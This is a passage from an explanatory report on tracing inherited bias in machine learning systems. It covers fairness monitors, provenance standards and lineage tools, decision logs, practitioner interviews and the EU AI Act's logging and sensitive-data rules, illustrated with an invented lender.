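At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. So a hospital that chose its setting using data from one population could get very different results on another. In the population with most of the misses, the gap had varied a lot during the first eight windows, which the monitor used as its baseline. The monitor therefore set a high alarm level that the real change often did not reach.

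The short learning period probably explains some of the false alarms too. The gap varied by about 5 points from window to window, so an average over eight windows can easily be off by 1.8 points, more than three times the allowance of 0.5. If the monitor's baseline is 1.8 points too low, the total grows by 1.3 points per window even when nothing has changed and reaches the average alarm level of 31 points after 24 windows.

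Narla's monitor uses a fixed limit of 10 points instead of learning a normal gap. It adds up any excess over that limit, with an allowance of 1 point, and raises an alarm when the total passes 10. Narla applied it to 21 combinations of model and dataset after a correction meant to equalise selection rates, then simulated a gradual return toward the original gap. The monitor flagged nine models within two steps, because the correction had never brought their gaps below the limit. It flagged five more after seven or eight steps of the simulated change. It never flagged the other seven, including one whose gap rose from 1 point to nearly 13, because the excess did not last long enough. Narla did not measure false alarms or run Amazon's method on the same data, so the case for adding up excesses still rests mainly on the arithmetic.

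### What an alarm reveals about the origin of a gap

If the lender's model had an inherited gap of 14 points from its first day, a CUSUM monitor that learned its baseline from live decisions would treat that gap as normal and never sound an alarm. A monitor with Narla's fixed limit would sound one at the fourth step. A lender that wants to catch inherited bias therefore needs a fixed standard, or at least a separate check of the gap at the start.

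Neither alarm would show whether the gap was inherited, since underfitting can produce a gap on the first day and an inherited bias can appear late. The pattern of a gap can help an investigator decide where to look for its cause, but doesn't establish it. In the Google Play data, German moderation changed at weekends, which suggests that the working hours of human moderators mattered more than anything the software had learned.

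Some monitors also try to explain the gaps they measure. FairCanary reuses explanations of individual predictions to calculate which input features contribute most to a gap in scores. For the lender, it might identify the applicant's district, but it would not show whether the model learned to penalise the district from the vendor's documents or from the officers.

Roy and colleagues tested a diagnostic meant to distinguish bias caused by a model's reliance on misleading features from bias caused by labels that are wrong more often for one group. It replaces the suspect features with typical values from a better-off group and measures how much the predictions change. It also compares how much predictions differ from recorded outcomes in each group. When only one cause was present and the diagnostic had the right list of suspect features, it identified the cause correctly in all 144 cases.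 When both causes were present, it could identify only one, which was the model in 21 cases and the labels in 27.

The diagnostic did worst when the researchers gave it the wrong features. The model caused the disparity in all 48 of those cases, but the diagnostic reported no material disparity in 36 and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12. Nothing in its output distinguished these answers from correct ones. Even its successes depended on a matching set of simulated patients with no planted disparity, which a real hospital would not have.

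## Recording where training data came from and how it was changed

When a fairness monitor finds a gap, the lender needs to know which files went into the model, how its programs changed them, and which applicants' records were dropped along the way. Many organisations work this out by hand. In a survey reported in *Vamsa* (Namaki, Floratou and colleagues, 2020), most participants from seven big-data companies said their teams spent several hours a week trying to identify the files and columns behind their models. Several tools now record this information automatically, but they differ greatly in how much detail they keep.

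### A graph of one training run

PROV, the provenance vocabulary that W3C published in 2013, describes history in terms of three types of things. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed features, such as a file or a particular version of a model. An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened. Seven core relations connect them:

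| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used | An activity began using an entity |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity came from another |
| wasInformedBy | One activity used something that another produced |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears responsibility for an entity |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent worked under another's authority |

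In W3C's notation for human readers, the invented lender could describe its January training run like this:

```
entity(applications)
entity(credit_file)
entity(training_file)
entity(base_model)
entity(loan_model)
activity(join_files)
activity(fine_tune)
agent(analyst)
agent(lender)
agent(vendor)

used(join_files, applications)
used(join_files, credit_file)
wasGeneratedBy(training_file, join_files)
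wasInformedBy(fine_tune, join_files)
used(fine_tune, training_file)
used(fine_tune, base_model)
wasGeneratedBy(loan_model, fine_tune)
wasDerivedFrom(loan_model, training_file)
wasDerivedFrom(loan_model, base_model)
wasAssociatedWith(fine_tune, analyst)
actedOnBehalfOf(analyst, lender)
wasAttributedTo(base_model, vendor)
```

An investigator can start at the loan model and follow the relations back to the applications and the credit file. The other branch ends at the base model, because the lender knows who made it but not what went into it.

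A record can follow the PROV standard and still contain very little. For example, it can give the time a file was created without naming the activity that produced it. PROV can also describe where the provenance statements themselves came from. It treats a *bundle*, a named set of these statements, as an entity, so a bundle can have an author and a date. The lender could put the vendor's account of the base model in one bundle and its own account of the fine-tuning in another. An auditor could then see which statements rest only on the vendor's word.

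### A join that loses part of a group

The graph shows that the lender joined two files, but not how the join changed who was in the data. A *join* combines two tables by matching rows that share an identifier, and the most common type discards any row without a match. Suppose 10,000 people applied, 80% from group A and 20% from group B, and the credit file has no match for 10% of group A and 40% of group B.

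| Step | Group A | Group B | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the applications | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Join to the credit file | 7,200 | 1,200 | 14.3% |
| Fill in missing incomes | 7,200 | 1,200 | 14.3% |
| Remove the group column | 7,200 | 1,200 | 14.3%, but no longer visible |

A log of file names would show that the program read the applications and the credit file and wrote the training file, whether or not the join lost anyone. Adding row counts would show that the join removed 1,600 people, but not which groups they belonged to. Even counts by group could mislead a hasty reader, since the join removed 800 people from each group.

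With row-level lineage, the lender gives every applicant an identifier at the start and carries it through each step. An investigator can then check which of the 2,000 identifiers in group B come out of each operation. All 2,000 go into the join and 1,200 come out, so the loss occurred in the join. The investigator can also use the 800 missing identifiers to look up the original applications, and might find that most of these people had recently moved to the country and had no credit history.

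This locates a change in the training data but doesn't show that the change caused a gap in the model's decisions. To find out, the lender would still have to train a model with the missing applicants included and compare the two models.

Including them can also cause problems. The lender could use a join that keeps unmatched applicants and leaves their credit fields blank, which would bring group B back to 20% of the data. But if the next step fills each blank with the most common value, 40% of group B will have made-up credit histories, compared with only 10% of group A. A check of group shares would not detect this, so the lender needs a record of individual values.

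### What each level of detail costs

If the training file has 30 columns, a record of the original join would need roughly the following number of entries:

| Level | Entries for the join | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 3 | Which files went into this model? |
| Column | 30 | Did the model use the applicant's district? |
| Row | 8,400 | Which applicants disappeared, and at which step? |
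| Cell | 252,000 | Where did this applicant's income figure come from? |

The storage required grows with every further step, so researchers have looked for ways to reduce it. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025) represents the lineage of a join as a three-dimensional grid of zeros and ones. A cell contains a 1 if a particular output row came from a particular pair of input rows. If the lender's credit file covered a million people, the full grid would have 84 trillion cells, but only 8,400 of them would contain a 1, so it is enough to store the positions of those cells.

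Belhajjame and colleagues also avoid storing a link for every cell. For each step, they record the type of operation and the columns it affected, then combine this with the row links when somebody asks about a particular value. If output row 212 came from application 305, and the step copied the income column unchanged, then the income in row 212 came from that application. This works well for tracing a value back, but to find out which incomes a program had filled in, the lender would also need to keep the table from before that step.

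A tool can collect row links in two ways. It can compare the tables before and after an operation and match their rows, or it can attach identifiers to the rows beforehand and see where they end up. Belhajjame and colleagues found the first method slow for joins of large tables, even with shortcuts. They attach identifiers for joins and compare row numbers for simple operations that preserve those numbers, such as filters. Their system keeps the lineage in memory so that a data scientist can query it while still writing the program. A lender that wanted to answer an auditor two years later would have to save the lineage.

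Chapman, Lauro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-Grained Provenance*, record the provenance of individual cells in PROV. They sort the usual operations into four classes, according to whether they remove data, add data, change values or combine two tables. Each class has a template for the PROV statements it should produce. Their software identifies an operation's class from how the data changed, so it can often handle new operations.

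One of their examples is a table of four customers, one of whom has no postcode. A step fills the blank with 32768, the most common postcode in the column. At the cell level, the new value is recorded as an entity that this step generated, with links to the values it came from. The old blank is recorded as an entity that the step *invalidated*, PROV's term for ending an entity's existence. The same kind of record would expose the made-up credit histories in group B. Chapman and colleagues tested the software on real machine learning pipelines and on synthetic business data. The software handles only tables, so it would not help with photographs or free text.

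Cell-level capture is becoming more practical. *Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy* (2025) reports preliminary results suggesting that careful memory management can keep the added delay reasonable for large operations in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) goes further and records individual arithmetic operations so that a calculation can be replayed. An older tool, noWorkflow, records each function call as one node, even if the function performs thousands of calculations. The lender probably doesn't need a record of the arithmetic, since a person dropped in a join is lost before most of the arithmetic begins.

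### Following groups through a pipeline

A lender that mainly wants to catch losses like the one in the join can use a tool that tracks group shares directly. Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter, in *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*, built one called mlinspect for programs written in Python, the language that most data scientists use. It works as follows:

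1. Before the program runs, mlinspect wraps each call to a library function so that it can observe what goes in and what comes out.
2. While the program runs, mlinspect recognises operations such as joins and filters and arranges them in a graph.
3. It attaches a label to each row, such as the person's age group, and carries the label forward even after the program has deleted that column.
4. After each operation, it counts the rows in each group and raises an alert if a group's share has changed by more than a set amount.

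The third step matters because developers often remove sensitive columns early. In the researchers' example, a program predicts which patients are at risk of serious complications, and it has to work equally well across age groups and races. The program drops the age-group column and then keeps only patients from certain counties. If those counties have unusually young populations, the filter changes the age mix of the data, but the column that would show the change has already been removed.

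mlinspect can also flag other faults in the same program. The program fills in missing race values with the most common race, just as blank genders became "male" in Schelter and Stoyanovich's example. It also converts surnames into numbers using a ready-made list that may lack rare non-Western names, and mlinspect can count the names missing from the list.

Somebody has to choose the threshold that triggers the alert. In the lender's join, group B's share falls by 5.7 percentage points, so a 5-point threshold would catch it. If group B had been only 1% of applicants, losing 40% of its members would have lowered its share to 0.67%, a drop of a third of a percentage point, which the same threshold would miss. A threshold based on relative change would catch both cases but would raise more false alarms for very small groups.

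Grafberger and colleagues measured how much mlinspect slows a program down. They ran four common operations twenty times each on tables of between 1,000 and 1,000,000 rows. The extra time grew in proportion to the number of rows. Most of it came from intercepting the calls and reading the data, so counting groups or tracking lineage added little. They expected the slowdown to be large relative to the operations, which run in highly optimised code. But training usually takes far longer than preparing the data, so the effect on the whole job may be small. The experiments did not measure how many real faults the tool finds or misses.

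The method also depends on how programmers write their code. Grafberger's 2024 overview, *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*, explains that the tool must be able to identify what each operation means. It can do this when a program calls a library's standard join function. If the lender's analyst had matched applicants to the credit file with a hand-written loop, mlinspect might not recognise the loop as a join. When a program merges duplicate rows, mlinspect keeps only one possible source for the result, because tracking all of them would be too slow.

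The tool also cannot determine whether a change is a fault. A filter that removes applicants under 18, for example, changes the age mix for a good reason. Grafberger, Guha and colleagues accept in *mlinspect*, a later description of the tool, that nobody can fully automate bias detection. A companion tool, mlwhatif, reruns a pipeline with a single change and compares the results. The lender could use it to check whether keeping the 1,600 unmatched applicants affects the fairness gap.

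### Finding the columns without running the program

An old program may be impossible to run again if the data or software it needs is gone. Vamsa, a tool developed by Namaki and colleagues, needs only the program's text. It is designed to identify each model that a script trains, the model's data source, and the columns used as features (inputs) or labels.

Vamsa turns the script into a graph of variables and the operations that connect them. It then uses a hand-built list of library functions to identify which variables are the model, the features and the labels. For example, the list shows that the first argument of a certain training command contains the features. Vamsa traces that variable back through the graph to the original file, recording any columns that the script selected or dropped. In one of the paper's examples, it can show that a model for predicting heart disease did not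 use patients' social security numbers.

Namaki and colleagues collected about 26,000 scripts from the data science competition site Kaggle and from public notebooks. They checked accuracy by hand on 150 scripts from each source. In the table, precision is the share of the columns Vamsa identified that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct columns that it identified.

| | Kaggle | Public notebooks |
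|---|---|---|
| Scripts in the large test | 1,200 | 24,800 |
| Scripts for which Vamsa found a set of columns | 80.9% | 74.5% |
| Columns used as features: precision | 91.4% | 90.5% |
| Columns used as features: recall | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| Columns left out: precision | 99.1% | 94.8% |
| Columns left out: recall | 97.7% | 96.6% |

The accuracy figures overstate how well Vamsa would work for a user, because the researchers chose the 300 scripts from those for which Vamsa could produce an answer. Vamsa found no columns in about a quarter of the public notebooks. Some of these were not failures, because the script never selected any columns or contained a training command that the programmer had disabled. But Vamsa also failed when a script chose columns by their contents, such as keeping every column with enough non-zero values. Identifying those columns requires looking at the data.

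Vamsa took 0.9 seconds on average even for scripts of 600 to 900 lines, so an organisation could scan every script it has. Such a scan would have helped an engineer at Microsoft who discovered that one column in a set of job logs was corrupt. Hundreds of teams read those logs every day, and she had to find out who had used the column. When the researchers ran Vamsa on the script behind one affected model, it correctly listed the corrupt column among the model's inputs.

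A lender that learned a "district" field had been standing in for race could search the same way for every model trained on that field. But Vamsa would not have detected the loss in the join, because it would have listed the right columns for the training file whether group B made up 20% of the rows or none.

### Training runs and systems with many programs

The tools so far concentrate on preparing data. *yProv4ML*, which Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, describe, concentrates on training. A developer adds logging commands to the training program, and the library saves three types of information:

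- *Artifacts*, which are files such as source code, saved versions of the model and other outputs.
- *Parameters*, which are values set once, such as the size of the model.
- *Metrics*, which change during training, such as the error, the power consumption and the use of graphics processors.

It divides a run into stages such as training, validation and testing, and writes everything to a PROV graph in JSON, a common text format. Different organisations' tools can then read the same file, whereas most machine learning frameworks save provenance in their own formats.

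Padovani and colleagues designed the library for large scientific models and tried it with Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, in a study of how such a model behaves as it grows. They describe the overhead as minimal. The data the library collects reflect their main concern, which is wasted computing time and energy. For the lender, it would identify the training file and the base model, but it would not show that 800 members of group B were missing. The lender could fix this with little effort by logging each group's share of the data as an additional metric.

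OpenLineage, an open standard for lineage messages, covers a wider range of systems in less detail. Databases, schedulers and other data tools can produce these messages, called *events*, as they run. A typical event gives its type (such as start, complete or fail), the time, a run identifier, the job name, and the input and output datasets. Optional attachments, called *facets*, can add column names, row counts, the code version, or which input columns each output column depends on.

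The event for the lender's join would name the applications and the credit file as inputs and the training file as output, perhaps with a count of 8,400 rows. Like the log of file names, it would not link individual rows. But events can trace data across several programs, while mlinspect covers only the program it is attached to. This is useful because the credit file may have passed through four programs run by three teams before the analyst opened it. A sensible lender would use events like these to find the right program, then use row-level lineage to examine what it did.

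### What people have to write down

Automatic tools record what programs do, but a lot of what matters about the officers' 200,000 decisions happened outside any program. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document answering a standard set of questions, including why the dataset was created, who paid for it, who collected the data and how they were paid, what cleaning was done, and which uses the creators would advise against.

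| | Automatic lineage | Datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Each operation the tool supports, every time it runs | Whatever the writer knows and is willing to disclose |
| The 800 people lost in the join | The exact step and the people affected | A mention, if somebody noticed |
| A branch that discouraged some applicants until 2016 | Nothing | A description, if somebody knew |
| After the data change | A new record with the next run | Out of date until somebody revises it |

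Written documents can be incomplete because their writers may have reasons to leave things out. Werder, Ramesh and Zhang, in *Establishing Data Provenance for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give the example of labelling. Companies often give this work to poorly trained workers, who make mistakes and may bring their own prejudices to it. Companies seldom disclose this practice, so the labels may be among the worst-documented parts of a dataset.

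Werder and colleagues also warn about data collected for one purpose and used for another. For example, a hospital orders a blood test to diagnose one disease, and a developer later uses the result to predict a different one. The data may be good enough for the first use but not the second, and it becomes unclear who is responsible for the errors. The lender's decision files have the same problem, because officers wrote them to process loans rather than to train a model to judge applicants.

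Machines can supply some of this context. Werder and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures whose results depended partly on the type of scanner and on whether staff had marked the scan as urgent. Both facts were available for each image, and a row-level record that kept them would let a researcher check whether the model's results were based on them or on the appearance of the bone.

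The best evidence on how well people document datasets concerns licences, not bias. In 2023, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets used to fine-tune language models in *The Data Provenance Initiative*. They traced each dataset to its creators and compared the original terms with those shown on popular hosting sites. The sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. A 2024 follow-up, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in the widely used datasets had limits on commercial use.

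The restrictions had disappeared as people copied, combined and republished the data. A licence is a short label with legal consequences, so people have more reason to preserve it than a note about who labelled the data or which groups were missing. Those notes probably survive less often, although neither audit measured that.

### Where the records stop

A lineage record covers only what happens to data after someone starts keeping the record. If the lender attaches identifiers when it exports the applications from its branch database, the record will account for every applicant in the export. It will omit people whom officers sent away before they filled in a form, and incomplete files that a clerk deleted in 2019. The table for the join would still show group B starting at 20%, even if group B had been 30% of the people who walked into a branch.

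The base model also raises a problem of scale. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, cites FineWeb, a 44-terabyte collection of web text with up to 15 trillion tokens. An eight-byte identifier for every token would take up 120 terabytes, nearly three times as much as the text. Identifiers for whole documents would need far less space. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, the collection has 15 billion documents, and linking each one to its source would take about 240 gigabytes per processing step, less than 1% of the size of the text.

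The lack of group labels on web pages is a bigger obstacle to row-level records of web text than storage is. The lender could count group B after each step because its table had a column for group membership. The developer of a language model would have to guess which groups each page concerns before it could tell whether a filter had removed too many pages about any one group, and wrong guesses would distort the counts.

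The lender is unlikely to see such records. Hohensinner and colleagues report that major developers keep the origins of their flagship models' training data secret for commercial reasons. If a developer also trained its model on text from another company's model, the sources behind that second model are unknown too. Even a complete list of documents would not show what the model learned from each one, because a model's weights contain no links back to the training data. Researchers can only estimate those links, through a process called *attribution*.

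The officers' reasons are the hardest thing to recover. A PROV record that links an agent to an activity can also name a *plan*, the set of steps the agent intended to follow. The lender could record each past decision as an activity, the officer as the agent, and the lending policy of the time as the plan. This would show what the officer was supposed to do, but not why the officer asked one applicant for two more documents and approved the next without asking for any.

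A *decision log* can preserve what an officer saw and wrote at the time, but only for decisions made after the lender starts keeping one. For older decisions, the lender could interview retired officers and add the transcripts to the graph as entities, each attributed to the officer interviewed. An auditor would then know whose recollection each transcript records, but not whether it is accurate.

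## Logging decisions in operation, in law and in practice

Lineage tools record how the lender built its model. Once the model is in use, each decision also depends on events outside the training program, such as a credit bureau correcting a file or a manager raising the cut-off score. If nobody records these events when they happen, an investigator usually can't reconstruct them two years later.

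### Following a decision across organisations

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose *decision provenance*, the use of provenance methods to record the whole chain that leads to an automated decision, along with the decision's later effects. The chain often passes through several organisations, and each usually cannot follow the data after passing it on.

A hypothetical lender gets each applicant's credit file from a bureau, which collected it from banks and phone companies. The lender's model produces a score, a rule turns the score into a decision, and the lender reports the application back to the bureau. Another lender may then use that report in its own model. If the bureau had mixed up the files of 300 people, tracing a strange refusal backward would lead to the bureau, and tracing forward from there would find the other lenders that had used the same files.

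A lender can also use these records before it makes a decision. Singh and colleagues suggest a rule that stops a model from processing data whose source is recognisably different from that of its training data. When the lender opened a branch in a district missing from its training data, it could have used such a rule to send the branch's applications to an officer.

Systems capture the information in two main ways. With *disclosed* provenance, programmers write code that records chosen facts, so the record omits anything they did not think to include. With *observed* provenance, the operating system or cloud platform records all the data that moves through it, which misses less, but the record can be enormous and confusing. Neither method captures what an employee was thinking, so someone has to write that down.

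Singh and colleagues present decision provenance as a concept and a research agenda, but they did not build or test a system. They expect it to complement the study of the models themselves. It can direct an auditor to the model that needs examining, but it does not replace the examination.

### The fields of a decision log

A decision log is the part of this record that the lender can keep without help from others. To be useful for studying bias later, it needs one entry per decision, with at least the following fields.

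| Field | Question the lender cannot answer without it |
|---|---|
| Input, or a hash of it | Would the model have decided differently if one fact about the applicant had been different? |
| Versions of the model, its training data and the credit file | Did the gap begin with a new model or with new data? |
| Threshold and any other rules | Did a change in the cut-off widen the gap? |
| Output, including the score | Does a given score mean the same thing for each group? |
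| Human override | Did the model or an officer decline this person? |
| Group, held separately | Is there a gap at all? |
| Later outcome | Did the model approve equal shares of the people in each group who would repay? |

A *hash* is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, so the lender can check whether an application in its archive is the one the model scored. But the lender can't run the model on a hash, so if it logs only hashes, it has to keep the original applications elsewhere for as long as it may want to repeat a decision. The administrator at St George's could test the admissions program by changing an applicant's race and sex because he had the applicant's details to enter.

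The input field also has to include anything the system looked up. This matters for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps and may keep a memory of earlier work. If an agent's notes on previous applicants influenced a decision, the application form alone is not enough to reproduce the decision.

Thresholds are easy to overlook because changing one does not change the model. Suppose a lender with a score threshold of 0.60 approves 64 of 100 applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B. If it raises the threshold to 0.65, it approves 60 and 38, and the gap grows from 14 percentage points to 22 with the same model and applicants. If the log contained only model versions and decisions, an investigator would probably look for a change in who had applied.

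Overrides can have a similar effect. At the original cut-off, officers might reject two of the applicants the model approved in group A and eight of those it approved in group B. The final approval rates are then 62% and 42%, and officers account for 6 points of the 20-point gap. If the log contains only the final decisions, all 20 points appear to come from the model. The lender then can't separate the officers' labels from the model's when it retrains in January.

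A field recording whether an officer agreed with the model may still not be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are inadequate when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. An officer who studied a file for ten minutes and one who clicked "approve" without opening it would leave the same entry. Recording the time spent and the documents opened would help distinguish them, but would also put officers under closer surveillance.

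The lender can protect data on applicants' race by giving each application a random identifier. The decision log contains the identifier but not the applicant's race, and a second table links identifiers to race. Officers and training programs cannot access the second table. A monitoring program joins the log and the table and returns only totals, such as the number of approvals in each group. Very small totals can still reveal individuals, so the program should withhold them.

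A lender has to keep the outcome field open until the loan has ended. If it approves some applicants by lottery, it also has to record each person's chance of selection. A hospital has to record each patient's treatment along with the outcome.

### What practitioners keep and what they cannot connect

In two recent studies, people who work on these systems described what they record. Neither study was about demographic bias, but both show how hard it would be to investigate such bias.

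Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Each session had four to nine participants, mostly data scientists and engineers, and lasted 54 to 82 minutes. Participants described real incidents and how they had noticed them and looked for the cause. The researchers then sorted the information teams had used into a catalogue. The table matches entries in that catalogue to the fields of a decision log.

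| Field | Closest information in the catalogue | Sessions, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Summary figures for the data given to the model | 5 |
| Model version | Descriptions of the model | 1 |
| Threshold and rules | Versions of the decision rules | 1 |
| Output | Summary figures for predictions | 6 |
| Final decision | Summary figures for actions taken | 4 |
| Group | Customer segments, such as country or type of device | 4 |
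| Outcome | Summary figures for results, such as sales | 4 |

Other teams may still keep version records, despite the low numbers for versions. Leest and colleagues found that organisations often capture version information by default but do not connect it to their monitoring. One participant said the team tracked configuration versions, but "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with a sudden change in the data. The same group also described spending two weeks finding a fault that had begun with a configuration change in the incoming data and passed through several stages before false positives increased.

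Most of the measures in the catalogue are totals and averages, and none is a fairness gap. Totals and averages can show that approvals fell on a Tuesday, but they cannot be broken down by race later if they were not calculated separately for each race originally.

The focus groups also show why thresholds and rules belong in the log. One participant estimated that the organisation had about a hundred times as many rules as models. Another described rules before, after and between the models, managed by different teams. A mistaken rule can be technically valid, so the system keeps running normally while making the wrong decisions.

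Outcomes were hard to obtain for business reasons as well as technical ones. Some teams made predictions for a small share of customers without acting on them, to see what happened without the model's influence. Other teams could not do this because of regulation or the consequences of leaving a problem untreated. A lender that approved some applicants by lottery would face the same obstacles.

*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports on interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with 16 practitioners from nine organisations, held between April and June 2026. One researcher coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes, which the three authors discussed. Nine of the 16 worked on automotive and other safety-critical AI, so the findings may apply less well to banks and hospitals.

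Several participants wanted to trace a system's behaviour back to the data that produced it. One of them, a data and AI architect, used the phrase "decision to model to data". An engineer contrasted older driving systems, whose parts could be checked separately, with newer ones that turn camera images directly into movements. When a newer system makes a mistake, engineers may have to run experiments to find out whether the images, the training data or the model caused it. In one case, an uneven mix of regions in the training data had led to a directional bias in a car's driving.

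Gopinath and colleagues also found an organisational reason for the difficulty. Different teams owned the data sources, the models and the checks, and nobody was responsible for the chain connecting them, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. Leest and colleagues heard similar accounts of faults that began in another team's system.

Both studies rely on what people said they did. Leest and colleagues did not check the accounts against dashboards or incident records. The counts in the table show what came up in conversation, so they are weak evidence of how common each practice is across industry. The agreement between the two samples is better evidence that the missing connections are a real problem, because the researchers asked different questions and studied mostly different industries.

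A fairly simple addition to fairness monitors would help with the problem that Leest and colleagues found. Each alarm could include a list of every change to the model, the rules and the data sources during the previous month. A change shortly before the alarm may be a coincidence, but the lender would have a short list of possible causes to test.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 applies its main record-keeping duties to *high-risk* systems. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, so the invented lender's model would count as high-risk if it operated in the EU. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A lender that adapts a purchased model and uses it for its own loans is probably both.

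The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed many of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

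| Subject | Article | Start date for a credit-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Use of sensitive data to find and correct bias | 4a | Already applies |
| Data governance | 10 | 2 December 2027 |
| Automatic logging | 12 | 2 December 2027 |
| Feedback loops | 15(4) | 2 December 2027 |
| Keeping logs | 19 and 26(6) | 2 December 2027 |
| Monitoring after release | 72 | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The last date may have little practical effect. Article 72 of the Act has not been postponed, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk have, so it is doubtful whether a lender has to comply before December 2027. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

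**Data governance.** Article 10(2), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers the origin of the data, the original purpose of collecting personal data, preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning, assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, and an examination for possible biases. The item on assumptions may be the most useful for tracing inherited bias. The lender would have to write down that its labels represent officers' decisions, not repayment. The developer of the hospital score would have had to state that it was using cost to represent a need for care. It is less clear whether Article 10 covers the vendor's documents for a purchased base model.

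*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum fields for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, but not for other high-risk uses such as credit scoring. The fields include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

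Providers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Article 19(2), in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, has banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

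**Feedback loops.** Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The lender keeps its model fixed for a year and then replaces it, so it is debatable whether the model continues to learn. A hospital model that never changes would seem to fall outside the rule, even if treatment altered the outcomes used to judge it.

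After a system is released, Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers supply part of this information. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* explains that Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider. They must also ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Neither article prescribes a particular fairness gap.

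The lender could also avoid most of these duties for years, because they apply to a high-risk system already in use before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amending regulation does not settle whether ordinary annual retraining counts as such a change. The systems most likely to contain old biases may therefore be the last to come under the rules, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

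### Permission to use sensitive data

Before the July amendment, the Act's permission to process sensitive data for bias detection covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to deployers and to the makers and users of other AI systems. Sensitive data here means the *special categories* of personal data that EU law protects most strictly, which include race, ethnic origin and health. Sex and age are not among them, so an organisation does not need this permission to compare men and women.

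A lender may use data on race only if the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. The lender must restrict and document access, use measures such as pseudonyms, and explain in its records why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

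Article 4a permits deployers to look for bias but explicitly does not oblige them to. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias from December 2027. The permission already applies, so they can prepare.

Two of the conditions make later tracing harder. Other parties are not allowed to receive or access the sensitive data, which seems to prevent the lender from sharing the data with its vendor or an outside research group. If the lender deletes the data after a correction, it cannot check the same applicants again when a similar gap appears in a later model. It can keep totals, such as the number of approvals in each ethnic group under each model version. Those would show the size of the earlier gap but would not let the lender test another explanation for it.

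### What the law requires and what an investigation needs

The Massachusetts settlement with the student lender Earnest binds only that company, but it is much more specific than Article 12 about what a lender has to keep.

| Record | EU AI Act, for a credit-scoring system | Massachusetts settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Input to each decision | Not named | Required |
| Model used | Not named, but logs must help identify substantial modifications | Required through an inventory with dates of use |
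| Path from prediction to decision | Not named | Required |
| Applicant's race | Permitted for bias detection under conditions | Not listed |
| Outcome | Part of general performance monitoring | Later default required |
| Training data | Origin and preparation | Training and test data |

The settlement would let an investigator reconstruct an individual decision more reliably, but the Act offers a clearer way to find out whether decisions differ by race. An American lender with an excellent log may still have to guess applicants' race. Tracing inherited bias would require both the settlement's detailed log and the kind of group data that Article 4a permits.

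The retention period matters as much. Suppose an officer overrules the model on 10 January 2028 and declines an applicant. Under the six-month minimum, the lender could delete the log entry in July. But the decision enters the training data in January 2029, and the lender uses the resulting model to approve loans until the end of that year. If those loans last 12 months, the last repayment results arrive in December 2030. To trace a gap in those results back to the officers' decisions, the lender would need to keep the entry for about three years.

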